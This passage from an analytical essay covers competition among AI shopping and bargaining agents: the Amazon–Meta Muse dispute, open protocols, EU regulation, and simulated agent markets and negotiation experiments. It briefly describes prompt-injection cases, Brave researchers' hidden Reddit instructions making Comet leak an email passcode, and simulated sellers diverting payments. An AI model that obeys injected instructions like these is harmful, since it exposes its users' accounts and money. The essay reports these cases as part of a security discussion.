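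Amazon objected that Meta had never told it about Muse's access, and that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, also reports a complaint that agents bypass Amazon's personalised pages and can show people products that don't fit their shopping history. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. It also says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If that machine is on Meta's servers, the Perplexity ruling may protect Meta less than it protected Perplexity.

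Amazon compared Muse to a food-delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable if Muse is a business that sells access to other people's shops, but if it is a tool that customers use to do their own shopping, it is closer to a web browser, and browser makers don't ask shops for permission. Amazon has its own agent that buys from other companies' sites, and it says this agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. So Amazon is asking Meta to follow a rule that it says it follows itself, although the rule is less of a burden on Amazon because few brands can do without Amazon.

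Advertising gives Amazon another reason to keep Muse out. It brings in $68.6 billion, nearly 10% of Amazon's annual revenue, according to Tyagi, in *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access*, and an agent might ignore the adverts. Suppose a shop earns m dollars from each sale and a dollars from the adverts a customer sees along the way. If it admits an agent that ignores adverts, it earns m on each of the agent's orders. If it blocks the agent, a share q of those customers come to the shop themselves, and it earns q(m + a) for each order the agent would have placed. Blocking pays if

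q > m / (m + a)

The table gives the result for two invented shops.

| | Earnings from the sale | Earnings from adverts | Blocking pays if more than this share comes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with many adverts | $5 | $4.00 | 56% |
| Shop with few adverts | $5 | $0.50 | 91% |

A shop with few adverts loses by blocking rival agents unless nearly all its customers are loyal. Walmart is closer to this case than Amazon is. Walmart's advertising business brought in $4.4 billion in the year to January 2025, less than 1% of its total revenue, though much of that total comes from physical shops. Walmart partnered with Muse early on and now admits it through the Agent Gateway, along with ChatGPT and Gemini. Walmart can still try to influence shoppers on its own terms through its assistant, Sparky.

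The same calculation shows who should pay whom. If 80% of the agent's users would come to the first shop anyway, blocking earns it $7.20 per order, so it would want at least $2.20 from the agent's provider to let the agent in. If only 40% would come, blocking earns $3.60, and the shop would pay the provider up to $1.40. Meta expects a small commission on Muse's transactions, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says outside agents could be welcome if there is a "fair exchange of value". Both positions make sense if Amazon is confident that its customers will come anyway and other shops are less confident that theirs will.

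Muse still has too few users to threaten Amazon by sending them to other shops. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that over a quarter of active users shopped with it and spent more than $200 on an average purchase. If 2.5 million Muse users each spent $200 a month at Amazon, they would spend $6 billion a year, less than 1% of Amazon's revenue, and many of them would still buy from Amazon if it blocked Muse. Meta would have much more bargaining power if Muse grew tenfold and its users stopped visiting shops themselves.

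Meta and Amazon have since started negotiating. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported in November that advertising and search were the main issues. The details come from unnamed sources, and the companies had not reached a deal. If advertising and search are the main issues, security concerns are probably not Amazon's only reason for blocking Muse.

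### What open protocols leave closed

The main protocols cover different parts of an agent's work.

| Protocol | What it standardises | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent connects to tools and data, such as a calendar or a stock list | Anthropic created it, then gave it to a foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation in December 2025 |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents describe their abilities to one another and pass on tasks | Google created it, then gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 |
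| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | How an agent finds a shop's products, places an order and follows it up | Google developed it with Shopify and several large retailers, and published it for anyone to use |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | How a shop can check that a visiting agent is one that Visa recognises | Visa |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | How an agent pays with a credential tied to that agent and to limits set by the cardholder | Mastercard |

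Neutral governance means that a shop that builds its systems around MCP needn't worry that Anthropic will start charging for the standard or change it to favour Claude. MCP also makes multi-homing cheaper, since one connection can serve agents from several providers.

But an open protocol covers only how the parties communicate. Suppose 1,000 shops sell the same kettle and all connect to an assistant through UCP. Each can send the assistant its price and delivery date in a standard form, but the assistant's provider still decides which three shops to mention. It could rank them by price, customer service record or commission, and the other 997 would have no grounds for complaint under the protocol.

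Platforms can also use identity checks to keep rivals out. Shops need to know whether a visitor with a customer's password is that customer's agent or a thief's. A login doesn't settle this, because people can log in and then start an agent. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identities and other ways to prove that a real person is behind an account. But once an agent reliably identifies itself, a shop can reliably block it, so even an honest agent's provider has good reason to hesitate to identify it. A rule that agents must identify themselves would favour established platforms unless it also limited when they could refuse entry.

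The same goes for payments. If most shops accepted only agents on Visa's list, a new provider would need Visa's approval before it could sell anything. A shop can also require payment through its own system, as Walmart does with Gemini's users. Google ranks the products and Walmart keeps the account and the payment, so neither controls the whole sale, even though both use the same protocol.

A website could charge agents instead of blocking them. Cloudflare, which manages web traffic for many sites, offers a "pay-per-crawl" service that lets a site bill agents for the pages they collect. Shahidi and colleagues see this as a way to make agents pay for the traffic they create. A charge that only covered the cost of serving that traffic would be hard to object to, but a shop that also earns money from adverts would probably want to charge more.

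### Bundling, and the case for keeping agents out

Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group, argues that bundling could tip the market. A company that owns a phone's operating system, a browser or a messaging app can build its own assistant into it, and many people never look for another. The built-in assistant may also work better because it gets permissions that a downloaded app can't, such as reading what is on the screen or acting inside other apps. As people use it more, its provider gets more data.

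So far, bundling has helped established companies but has not given them control of the market. Gemini has grown partly because of Google's place on Android phones, but ChatGPT still has far more users, even though OpenAI owns no major operating system. This may be a poor guide to the market for agents, because agents need more access than chatbots do. A chatbot only needs a text box, whereas an agent asked to move a dentist's appointment and tell the user's boss needs the calendar, the email account and perhaps the phone itself. The company that controls the phone's operating system can make those steps easy for its own agent and difficult for others.

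Platforms do have serious reasons to restrict access. An agent reads text written by strangers and can mistake it for instructions from its user, a weakness called prompt injection. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions, fetching a one-time passcode from the user's email and posting it in a reply on Reddit. An agent with access to someone's Amazon account could do similar damage, and the customer would probably expect Amazon to fix it.

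Privacy is also a fair concern, because a list of past orders can reveal a pregnancy or an illness. The argument about quality is weaker, because someone who gets poor recommendations from Muse can stop using it, and Amazon doesn't need to make that decision for them. An agent's mistakes affect Amazon mainly when they lead to returns or angry calls to Amazon's customer service.

These risks justify some restrictions but don't by themselves justify a complete ban. The approvals and spending limits in Walmart's gateway reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do, but they don't stop an agent from leaking private information, so a platform could reasonably demand more. A regulator could ask whether the platform would accept a rival's agent that met the same security standard as its own, because if it wouldn't, security is probably not the real reason for the ban.

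### WhatsApp and the Digital Markets Act

European regulators faced this question when Meta changed the rules for WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced that, from January 2026, companies whose main product was a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, could no longer offer it through WhatsApp's service for businesses. An airline could still use AI to answer its passengers, and Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said that the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes, and that people could find rival assistants in app stores and on the web.

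In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. In February 2026 the European Commission, acting under ordinary EU competition law, told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent lasting harm while an investigation continues. Its preliminary view was that Meta had probably abused a dominant position, and that WhatsApp was an important way for assistants to reach users. Waiting for a final decision would have been risky because such cases often take years, and an assistant with no users may not survive that long.

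Meta offered in March to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. A high fee could have almost the same effect as a ban. If it were 5 cents a message, a user who received 200 replies a month would cost the assistant's provider $10, and most users of assistants pay nothing. Meta would not have to pay another company for its own assistant's messages. An order that gives rivals access therefore does little to help them unless it also limits the fee.

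The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules that apply before any abuse occurs. They cover gatekeepers, firms whose products other businesses must use to reach customers. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its owner is large enough. The law lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, although the Commission named none when it chose the first gatekeepers in September 2023. It has no separate category for AI agents.

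The DMA already helps rival agents on phones. The owner of a regulated operating system must let people change certain default settings and give competitors access, free of charge, to the features that its own services use. It may restrict that access to protect the system's integrity, but it must justify the restrictions as strictly necessary and proportionate. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must comply. One set of proceedings covered the Android features that Gemini uses, and another covered the search data that Google must share, including whether AI chatbot providers could receive it.

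The law would do much less for Muse at Amazon. Amazon's marketplace is a regulated service, so customers can ask it to pass their data, possibly including past orders, to a company they choose. But the duty to open up technical features covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not shops. An agent might therefore get to see a customer's past orders but would have no right to place new ones.

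### Agents that answer to their users

A portable agent doesn't necessarily serve its user. Muse counts as a bring-your-own agent at Amazon because Amazon doesn't run it. But Meta does, and expects commission from the shops. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar propose a stricter test in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). They want people to have "agent advocates" that users control, so that neither today's platforms nor the companies trying to replace them decide what the agents do.

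To support agents that are loyal to their users, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar call for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own. They also want open standards for connecting agents and keeping them safe, and rules that stop platforms from shutting agents out. Without such rules, even a perfectly loyal agent might get only a warning message from Amazon.

Cost is the most obvious drawback. A platform can give its agent away and fund it through adverts or commissions, but an advocate can't do that without creating the conflict of interest it is meant to avoid. At EY's estimate of $1.20 for a complex task, one such task a day would cost about $36 a month. Many people would rather have a free agent that slightly favours the platform, and public funding for the rest would compete with other government spending.

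A user's own agent may also do the job worse than the platform's agent. Shahidi and colleagues warn that it lacks the platform's data and special tools, and that the user has to maintain it. A person might reasonably use Sparky, Walmart's agent, to find the right size of air filter and an independent agent to check whether Walmart is the right shop.

An advocate that works across many services is also harder to secure, because it needs access to a user's accounts on all of them. Hijacking a shop's own agent might expose one account, while hijacking an advocate could expose a person's email, bank and medical records together. A large provider can pay for monitoring and compensate its customers when something goes wrong, but a user who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to turn to. If courts keep treating the user as the one who enters a website, a shop with a complaint about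 the agent may also be able to sue only that user.

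## Do simulated markets of AI agents concentrate?

Simulated markets of AI agents can become concentrated even when all the agents start equal, because customers return to agents with a good record and an AI agent, unlike a person, can take on any number of jobs at once. How concentrated a market becomes depends heavily on the simulation's rules, so the experiments so far are better evidence of how concentration could arise than of how concentrated real markets will be.

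### Ten equal agents

Suppose ten equally good agents compete for work. Every day ten clients arrive one after another, and each hires one agent. Clients can't observe quality directly, so they go by reputation, which here is just the number of jobs an agent has completed. (To keep the sums simple, a job counts as soon as the agent accepts it.)

If each agent can do only one job a day, reputation makes no difference to how the jobs are divided. The first client may hire the most experienced agent, but the second has to hire someone else, and by the end of the day all ten agents have worked.

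Suppose that agents can run copies of themselves and do any number of jobs at once. A client's chance of hiring an agent is proportional to one plus the number of jobs that agent has completed, so the agent that gets the first job is twice as likely as any other to get the second. In the long run, the leader has about 29% of the work on average and the least popular agent has about 1%. Luck alone determines which agent leads, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. If every client instead hires the most experienced agent, the first one hired gets all the work.

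| Limit per agent | How clients choose | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job a day | Any rule | 10% | 1,000 |
| None | In proportion to experience | about 29% | about 1,820 |
| None | Always the most experienced | 100% | 10,000 |

The limit keeps the agents equal only because there is a job for each of them. With five clients a day who always prefer experienced agents, the five agents hired on the first day would keep all the work. Each would have 20% of the market, and the HHI would be 2,000.

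### A job market for agents

A much more detailed job market comes from Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. Their simulation, AI-Work, resembles a freelance site such as Upwork. In each round, an agent either bids for up to five jobs or gives up that round's income to train in one skill. The platform ranks the bids by a score:

reputation^0.6 × (bid ÷ client's budget)^−0.4

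It then assigns the jobs, up to a limit for each agent. Good work raises an agent's reputation for that type of job. Reputation matters more than price in this formula, so an agent with half its rival's reputation has to bid about 35% of the rival's price to get the same score.

Chiu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents do equally well and close to 1 if one agent gets everything. They first ran the market with 100 agents that chose their actions at random. The Gini was 0.70 when every job needed the same skill, but only 0.24 when there were 64 types of job. Raising the number of jobs an agent could do at once from one to eight increased the Gini sharply when there were few types of job, because the agents with the best reputations could take most of the work. With many types, the increase was much smaller, since agents could specialise.

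A market can have a high Gini without a few agents controlling it. If 30 of the 100 agents shared all the work equally, the Gini would be 0.70 but the HHI would be only 333. The Gini of 0.70 therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that a single agent can dominate a market with one type of job, though the claim may be right.

These agents acted at random, so the result comes from the rules, not from the weaknesses of any particular language model. Chiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models.

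| Agents | Types of job | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.57 |

Half of the agents in these markets had a better prompt than the rest, but that explains only part of the inequality. The gap in average income between the two halves would alone produce a Gini of just 0.17 in the smallest market, and 0.05 in the market with 64 agents and four types of job. The reason larger markets were more unequal is less clear. The paper attributes this to fewer jobs per agent, but by its own account the number of jobs grew roughly in line with the number of agents.

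Several rules in AI-Work limit concentration. Reputation reflects the average quality of recent work, and all the jobs of one type that an agent does in a round count as a single score. Unlike in the example with ten agents, a busy agent therefore doesn't build a reputation faster. Agents that bid but win nothing get free training, and newcomers start with a reputation close to the average for recent work. Real clients rarely train the bidders they reject, so a real market could be more concentrated than this one.

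Other changes could make reputation matter less. If a client can easily check a piece of software by running tests on it, the developer's record hardly matters. Chiu and colleagues expect such checks, if reliable, to push agents towards competing on price alone. A platform could also send some work to agents with weak reputations.

### Which agents won, and what they earned

In another experiment, eight language models competed against two simple fixed strategies, and each agent could do three jobs at once. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B came first with 15.0% of the market, followed by GPT-5 with 14.2%, although the margins of error are too wide to tell which did better. GPT-OSS-120B won jobs mainly by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

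The ten average shares give an HHI of roughly 1,150, well below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. But each share is an average over ten runs, so individual runs could have been more concentrated than this figure suggests. If a different agent had taken the whole market in each run, every agent would still have averaged 10%.

Agents that run on the same model can also end up with different market shares. When Chiu and colleagues ran all the language-model agents on GPT-5, those told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead averaged 14.3% of the market, while those told only to reason step by step averaged 9.7%.

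Open bidding, which let agents see the previous round's winning prices, reduced what they earned per job. Agents undercut one another, and late in the simulation the average winning bid was 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% without open bidding. Winning bids fell in all ten versions of the market tested, though in some other simulations language models have colluded to keep prices high. The claim that open bidding discourages training has weaker support. Late in the simulation, agents trained less in five of the ten versions, but as much or more in the other five.

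Agents in AI-Work have no running costs, so low prices never force one out. In a real market, a price war could leave only the agents that are cheapest to run, or those whose owners can afford to lose money the longest.

The experiment on flat fees compared them with performance pay. Under a flat fee, the client pays the full bid however good the work is. Under performance pay, the platform multiplies the bid by a quality score between 0 and 1. With performance pay, agents trained in 24% of rounds instead of 19%, and the clients' average utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66. The results don't include the effect on wages, but if agents made the same bids under both systems, an agent whose work scored 0.6 would earn 40% less under performance pay. Weak agents would therefore earn more under flat fees, unless they had to lower their bids to get any work.

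### Customers who learn from experience

A market can also concentrate without public reputations, because customers remember which agents served them well. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who chose between language models to answer factual questions. At each step, five users got a question and picked a model based on their current preferences, occasionally experimenting. Each then adjusted those preferences based on whether the answer was correct.

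The researchers ran two markets, each with six models for 100 steps, then added a seventh for another 100. In one market, the seventh was Qwen3, which had the best score on a standard test with the same kind of questions. In the other, Qwen3 was there from the start, and DeepSeek V3.2, a middling model, joined late.

Kim and colleagues also calculated a "fair" share for each model, proportional to its test score. The table compares the HHI under those fair shares with the HHI in the simulation.

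| Market | Period | HHI with fair shares | Actual HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 enters late | Before entry | 1,908 | 1,941 |
| Qwen3 enters late | After entry | 1,800 | 2,430 |
| DeepSeek enters late | Before entry | 2,158 | 3,177 |
| DeepSeek enters late | After entry | 1,800 | 3,789 |

The HHI rose in both markets after a new competitor entered, though it would have fallen if market shares had followed test scores. Concentration might have risen even without the newcomer, because users were still learning which models were accurate. Kim and colleagues don't report a comparison in which nobody entered.

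The same seven models competed in the second half of both markets. Qwen3 had 57.8% of the questions in the market where it had been present from the start, but 36.0% in the one it had just joined. DeepSeek's share was about the same either way, at 11.6% as an established model and 12.0% as a newcomer. An early start seems to have helped Qwen3, the best model, far more than DeepSeek, an average one. Kim and colleagues suggest that a concentrated market makes it hard for a newcomer to win the share its quality would justify, but DeepSeek fell short of that share by only 1.2 percentage points.

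Luck probably had a large effect on these numbers. Every reported share corresponds to a whole number of the 500 choices in each half, which suggests that each market ran only once. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek had almost identical test scores, yet DeepSeek's share was more than twice Llama's in the second half of both markets. A few wrong answers early on could have put users off Llama. The test score also depends on how often a model declines to answer, whereas the users cared only about correct answers.

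Whether the "fair" shares are fair is also debatable. The models were all free and the users cared only about accuracy, so if they had known that Qwen3 was the most accurate, they would have chosen it every time. Qwen3 would then have had 100% of the market, and the users would have got more correct answers. Differences in price, speed or speciality would give users reasons to choose different models.

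Kim and colleagues also propose measuring retention, which is how often users keep choosing an agent after they first try it. If someone tries an agent and uses it for three of their next ten questions, its retention for that user is 30%. A specialist agent could have high retention and a tiny market share. The main experiment reports only market shares and concentration, so it doesn't show whether Qwen3 kept individual users or repeatedly won many of them back. Newer models would change which one wins, but not necessarily how users learn, because the simulated users follow fixed rules.

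### When the fastest seller wins

A seller can also win customers by answering first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant agents order from service agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, messages some of them, receives proposals and pays for one. Its customer wants certain items and features, such as tacos and outdoor seating, and values an order at twice the usual price if it provides all of them and at nothing otherwise. Consumer welfare is the total value of the orders minus what the customers pay.

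When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, lengthening the list of results from three to 100 lowered welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model could do at the time. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, so adding sellers to such a market may add little competition.

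Bansal and colleagues think part of the problem is first-proposal bias, a tendency to accept whichever offer arrives first. Assistants chose the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but the advantage was 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, since it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

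First-proposal bias doesn't concentrate a market if all sellers are equally fast, because each will be first about equally often. It can concentrate the market if one seller is always faster. Suppose three sellers compete for every order, and the two slower ones are equally likely to come second. The fastest seller then benefits from the bias on every order.

| Assistants accept the first proposal | Each share if speeds are equal | Fastest seller's share if it is always first | HHI if it is always first |
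|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 33% | 60% | 4,400 |
| Every time | 33% | 100% | 10,000 |

In the second row, a slower seller would gain nothing by halving its price or improving its food, because the assistants would never compare its offer with others. It would do better to spend the money on a faster agent. The fastest seller could raise its price without losing orders, as long as the assistants still found its offers acceptable.

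This is an inference from the bias, since the experiment didn't measure concentration and its agents didn't learn from earlier sales. It also isn't clear that the assistants would have turned down a better offer. A related test on the order of search results used three identical businesses. If the three proposals were equally good too, accepting the first did the customer no harm. The fall in welfare with longer lists suggests that assistants do accept poor offers, but it could also come from trouble handling so much text.

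A dishonest seller could capture the market even more directly through prompt injection. Some businesses in the simulation put injections in their descriptions, and with GPT-4o and two small open-weight models this often diverted all payments to the business that did so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, so this weakness varies a lot between models and may matter less with newer ones.

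Bansal and colleagues found first-proposal bias in every model they tested, but those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the bias may be easy to fix. A developer could make an assistant wait for several quotes before it pays. A platform could hold proposals until a deadline and deliver them together. The stronger models showed little preference for any position in a list of search results, which suggests they might compare proposals more fairly if they saw them all at once. But a platform that sells its own products may not want to delay proposals if its agent usually replies first.

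## Do stronger agents win more when agents bargain?

When agents haggle instead of accepting the first proposal, the stronger ones usually get better terms for their principals. The advantage can be a few per cent of the price or a large part of the profit, depending on the model, the agent's role and its opponent. If the advantage is worth more than the stronger agent costs, both sides have a reason to buy that agent. Demand can then concentrate on the best model even without a network effect.

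### How patience divides a surplus

Suppose a seller would accept anything above $20 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. A sale creates a surplus of $10, and the price determines how they share it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players who take turns proposing a split until one accepts the other's proposal. To a player with patience d, a dollar in the next round is worth d dollars now, where d is less than 1.

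Each player offers the other exactly what the other could get by refusing. If x₁ is the share that the first player keeps when proposing, and x₂ is the share that the second keeps when proposing, then

x₁ = 1 − d₂x₂ and x₂ = 1 − d₁x₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first mover's share:

x₁ = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

If both players have a patience of 0.9, the first mover gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. The other accepts 47% because refusing would get it 53% one round later, which is worth only 47% now. If the first mover's patience is 0.95 and the other's is still 0.9, the first mover gets about 69%. That player would still get about 66% if it moved second, so patience matters much more here than moving first.

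Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so an extra round may barely delay a deal. Faster bargaining removes the advantage of moving first but not that of being patient. If each round in the second example took a tenth of the time, the more patient player would get about 67% whoever moved first.

Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount in each round. If the first mover loses less per round than the other player, it gets the whole surplus, even if the difference is tiny. Taken literally, this means an agent that costs less to run could beat one that costs more.

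Intelligence makes no difference in either version of the model, because the players never make mistakes and know everything about each other. A more capable agent can win more only where real bargaining departs from the model, for example when its opponent miscalculates.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tests how closely language models follow this kind of theory. In its game, a seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer can resell them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be around 40 or 80 units. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and each knows how patient the other is.

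Nine models played this game against copies of themselves. The more patient side generally won more, but its advantage was smaller than theory predicts. A buyer with a patience of 0.9 facing a seller with a patience of 0.4 should get about 91% of the surplus, but got 71%. With these patience values reversed, the buyer should get 13%, but got 40%. All the factors in Liang and Xu's analysis together explained only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of that explained variation to patience, which is about 14% of the total variation.

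### Sending an agent with different preferences

Someone who needs a car by Monday is in a weak bargaining position, but she can send an agent who doesn't care about the deadline. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by delegating to someone with different incentives. Hadfield and Koh note that the principal often wants an agent who is less desperate to agree.

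Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied a similar idea to company managers in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner can gain by rewarding the manager partly for sales, because rivals produce less when they face a manager eager to sell. But if every owner does this, the firms together produce more and earn less.

A principal can choose an AI agent's objective quite freely, whereas a human manager's preferences are hard to change. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game" in which principals first choose what their agents want, and the agents then bargain. Hadfield and Koh warn that the game could become a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus.

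In the lamp sale, for example, suppose the buyer can send an agent that refuses to pay more than $22, and the seller can send one that refuses to take less than $28. Two flexible agents would agree on $25.

| | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent insists on $28 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer gains $5, seller gains $5 | Buyer gains $2, seller gains $8 |
| Buyer's agent insists on $22 | Buyer gains $8, seller gains $2 | No sale |

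A stubborn agent is the better choice against a flexible one, but two stubborn agents lose a sale that would have benefited both principals. If neither principal knows what the other will choose, in one equilibrium each sends a stubborn agent 60% of the time. They lose 36% of sales, and each gains $3.20 on average instead of $5.

Stubbornness works only if the other side believes it is real. An agent's instructions are normally private, so its opponent may treat a refusal as a bluff. Agents that could read each other's code would find such refusals easier to believe.

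The risk that talks will break down also limits toughness. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, a tougher player wins a bigger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The player with the bigger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the two towards an equal split.

Liang and Xu tested a mild form of strategic delegation by changing the patience stated in one agent's instructions. The opponent saw this stated figure and had a patience of 0.9 itself. When the principal's true patience was also 0.9, honest instructions gave sellers the best average result with all nine models. Buyers did better with five of the nine when the instructions understated their patience, the opposite of what Rubinstein's formula suggests. When a seller's true patience was 0.7, overstating it helped the seller with seven models.

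These gains are probably exaggerated, because Liang and Xu compared three settings and picked the best one afterwards. They also changed only one side's instructions at a time, so they didn't test whether two strategic principals would ruin each other's deals.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the most realistic of these experiments because it involved real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 to spend on one another's things. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then found trading partners, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking anyone for approval.

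Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees exchanged the goods after its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

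For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. The published p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers, so the true gaps could be trivial or much larger. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, the average difference was $3.64. For example, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold it for $35.

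Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals, so some of the advantage may come from finding better trading partners rather than from haggling. Anthropic also sells both models and charges more for Opus, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

Opus users also completed about two more deals than Haiku users, and the average participant completed fewer than six in each market. The extra deals could matter more than the price gap, but only if people wanted what their agents bought, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

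The participants didn't seem to notice that Haiku had got them worse terms. They rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 was the midpoint and each end meant that one side had been treated unfairly. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. But if the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, the averages could be near the midpoint even if the deals were unfair, because a deal that favoured an Opus buyer would cancel out one that favoured an Opus seller.

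Another test used the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred their Opus market and 11 preferred their Haiku market. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. The survey suggests that the disadvantage of having Haiku was hard to see, though it doesn't prove that it was invisible. Someone who buys a lamp for $22 can't know that another agent would have got it for $19.50.

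How people told their agents to bargain seemed to matter less. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, how much sellers got or how much buyers paid. Anthropic notes that this partly conflicts with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform. If skilful instructions can make up for a weaker model, people have less reason to pay for the best one.

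### Does the seller's or the buyer's agent matter more?

In Project Deal, a better model helped sellers and buyers about equally. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that it helped sellers much more than buyers. Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had a budget ranging from below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

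When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points. The pattern was similar with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger opponent, so GPT-3.5's weakness doesn't fully explain the difference.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Average payment compared with the first row |
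|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |

Zhu and colleagues say that the weak seller in the last row earns 14% less, but that figure measures what the buyer pays, not the seller's profit. For an item that retails at $100 and costs the seller $70, raising the discount from 6.1% to 17.4% cuts the profit from about $24 to about $13. The average payment in the first row is more than $1.4 million, so expensive properties largely determine the percentages in the last column.

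A known retail price may explain part of the difference between the roles, since a seller can hold firm at that price while the buyer has to guess how low the seller could go. But Liang and Xu's game had no retail price, and the seller's model seemed to matter more there too. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the smaller GPT-5-mini raised a seller's share by 7 or 14 points, depending on the buyer, and a buyer's share by 3 or 10 points, depending on the seller.

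An agent that gets the best price doesn't necessarily earn the most money. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o3 was the best at getting discounts and resisting them, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit as a seller, about 13 times GPT-3.5's.

Weaker agents also broke their principals' limits more often. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, while every other model did so in less than 5%. Some agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Agents with small budgets got bigger discounts, with an average difference of up to nearly nine percentage points. Part of this difference is automatic, because an agent that respects a budget below the retail price can't buy anything without a discount. Only the rest could support giving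 an agent a lower limit than the true one, as Schelling's argument suggests.

### Do the strongest models still differ?

Stronger models rarely accept a deal that loses money. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse such deals. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the three oldest still accepted them 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the mid-range models and zero for the three flagships, which were the most capable models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in the study.

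Most of these failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that didn't reason before answering. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and claimed that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. A simple program could catch that mistake by comparing the payment with the cost, so avoiding it doesn't require a flagship model.

The flagships still differed widely in how much of the surplus they won. The table gives the buyer's average share for each pairing.

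| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
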